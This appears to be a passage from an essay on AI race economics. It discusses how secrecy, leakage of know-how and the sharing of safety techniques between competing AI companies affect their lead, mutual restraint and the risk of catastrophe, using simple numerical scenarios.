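Whether stricter security is worthwhile depends on whether the company cares more about its own progress or its lead. Suppose the leader's research produces 5 units of know-how a year, 40% of which leaks to the follower, and the follower's produces 3, none of which leaks. Both gain 5 units a year, so the lead stays the same. If stricter security halves the leak to 20% but slows the leader's research by 10%, the leader gains 4.5 units a year and the follower 3.9. The lead then grows by 0.6 units a year, even though the leader progresses more slowly.

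A leader that cared only about its lead would accept a slowdown of up to 25% for such a reduction in leakage. If it also valued the know-how itself, at the earlier rates of 1 per unit of know-how and 2 per unit of lead, it would accept no more than 15%. Secrecy also makes hiring harder, since researchers like to publish work that builds their reputation.

Successful secrecy also raises the reward for research. In the two-firm example, going from complete leakage to none doubles each firm's research from 1.43 to 2.86, even though neither firm ends up with lower costs. A company that prevents leaks may therefore intensify the research race as well as slow its rivals.

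Secrecy about progress also makes it harder for rivals to hold back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each pause or speed up while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the risk of disaster is high enough, they can restrain themselves without a regulator, because each knows the other will respond if it races ahead. But a company that can hide its latest capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes racing ahead more attractive. The longer it can hide them, the harder the restraint is to sustain.

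A company could tell a regulator or its rivals how capable its unreleased models are and still keep its training methods secret. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may also make competitors race harder. Fudenberg and Koh's result strengthens the case for such openness, at least between companies that are trying to hold each other to a slower pace, but it is not an argument for publishing training methods.

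### Sharing safety findings and withholding the rest

Companies could also be more open about some kinds of know-how than others. Bostrom regards openness about safety techniques as "unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else. Sharing a safety technique can also benefit the company that found it. In Gan's scenario, the three companies have a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose one of them finds a technique that cuts a company's hazard by 10%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises to 26.2% if only that company uses the technique, and to 28.7% if all three do.

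Some of this benefit may be lost if companies respond to better safety by going faster. Gan tests this with a scenario in which safety research is 25% more productive. If companies kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Sharing safety findings still reduces the risk in this scenario, but it does not slow the race.

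The two kinds of know-how are also hard to separate. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to customers, so a company that publishes it helps its rivals improve their products. Companies will probably be most willing to share the findings that hurt their business least, which may not be the ones that would reduce the danger most.
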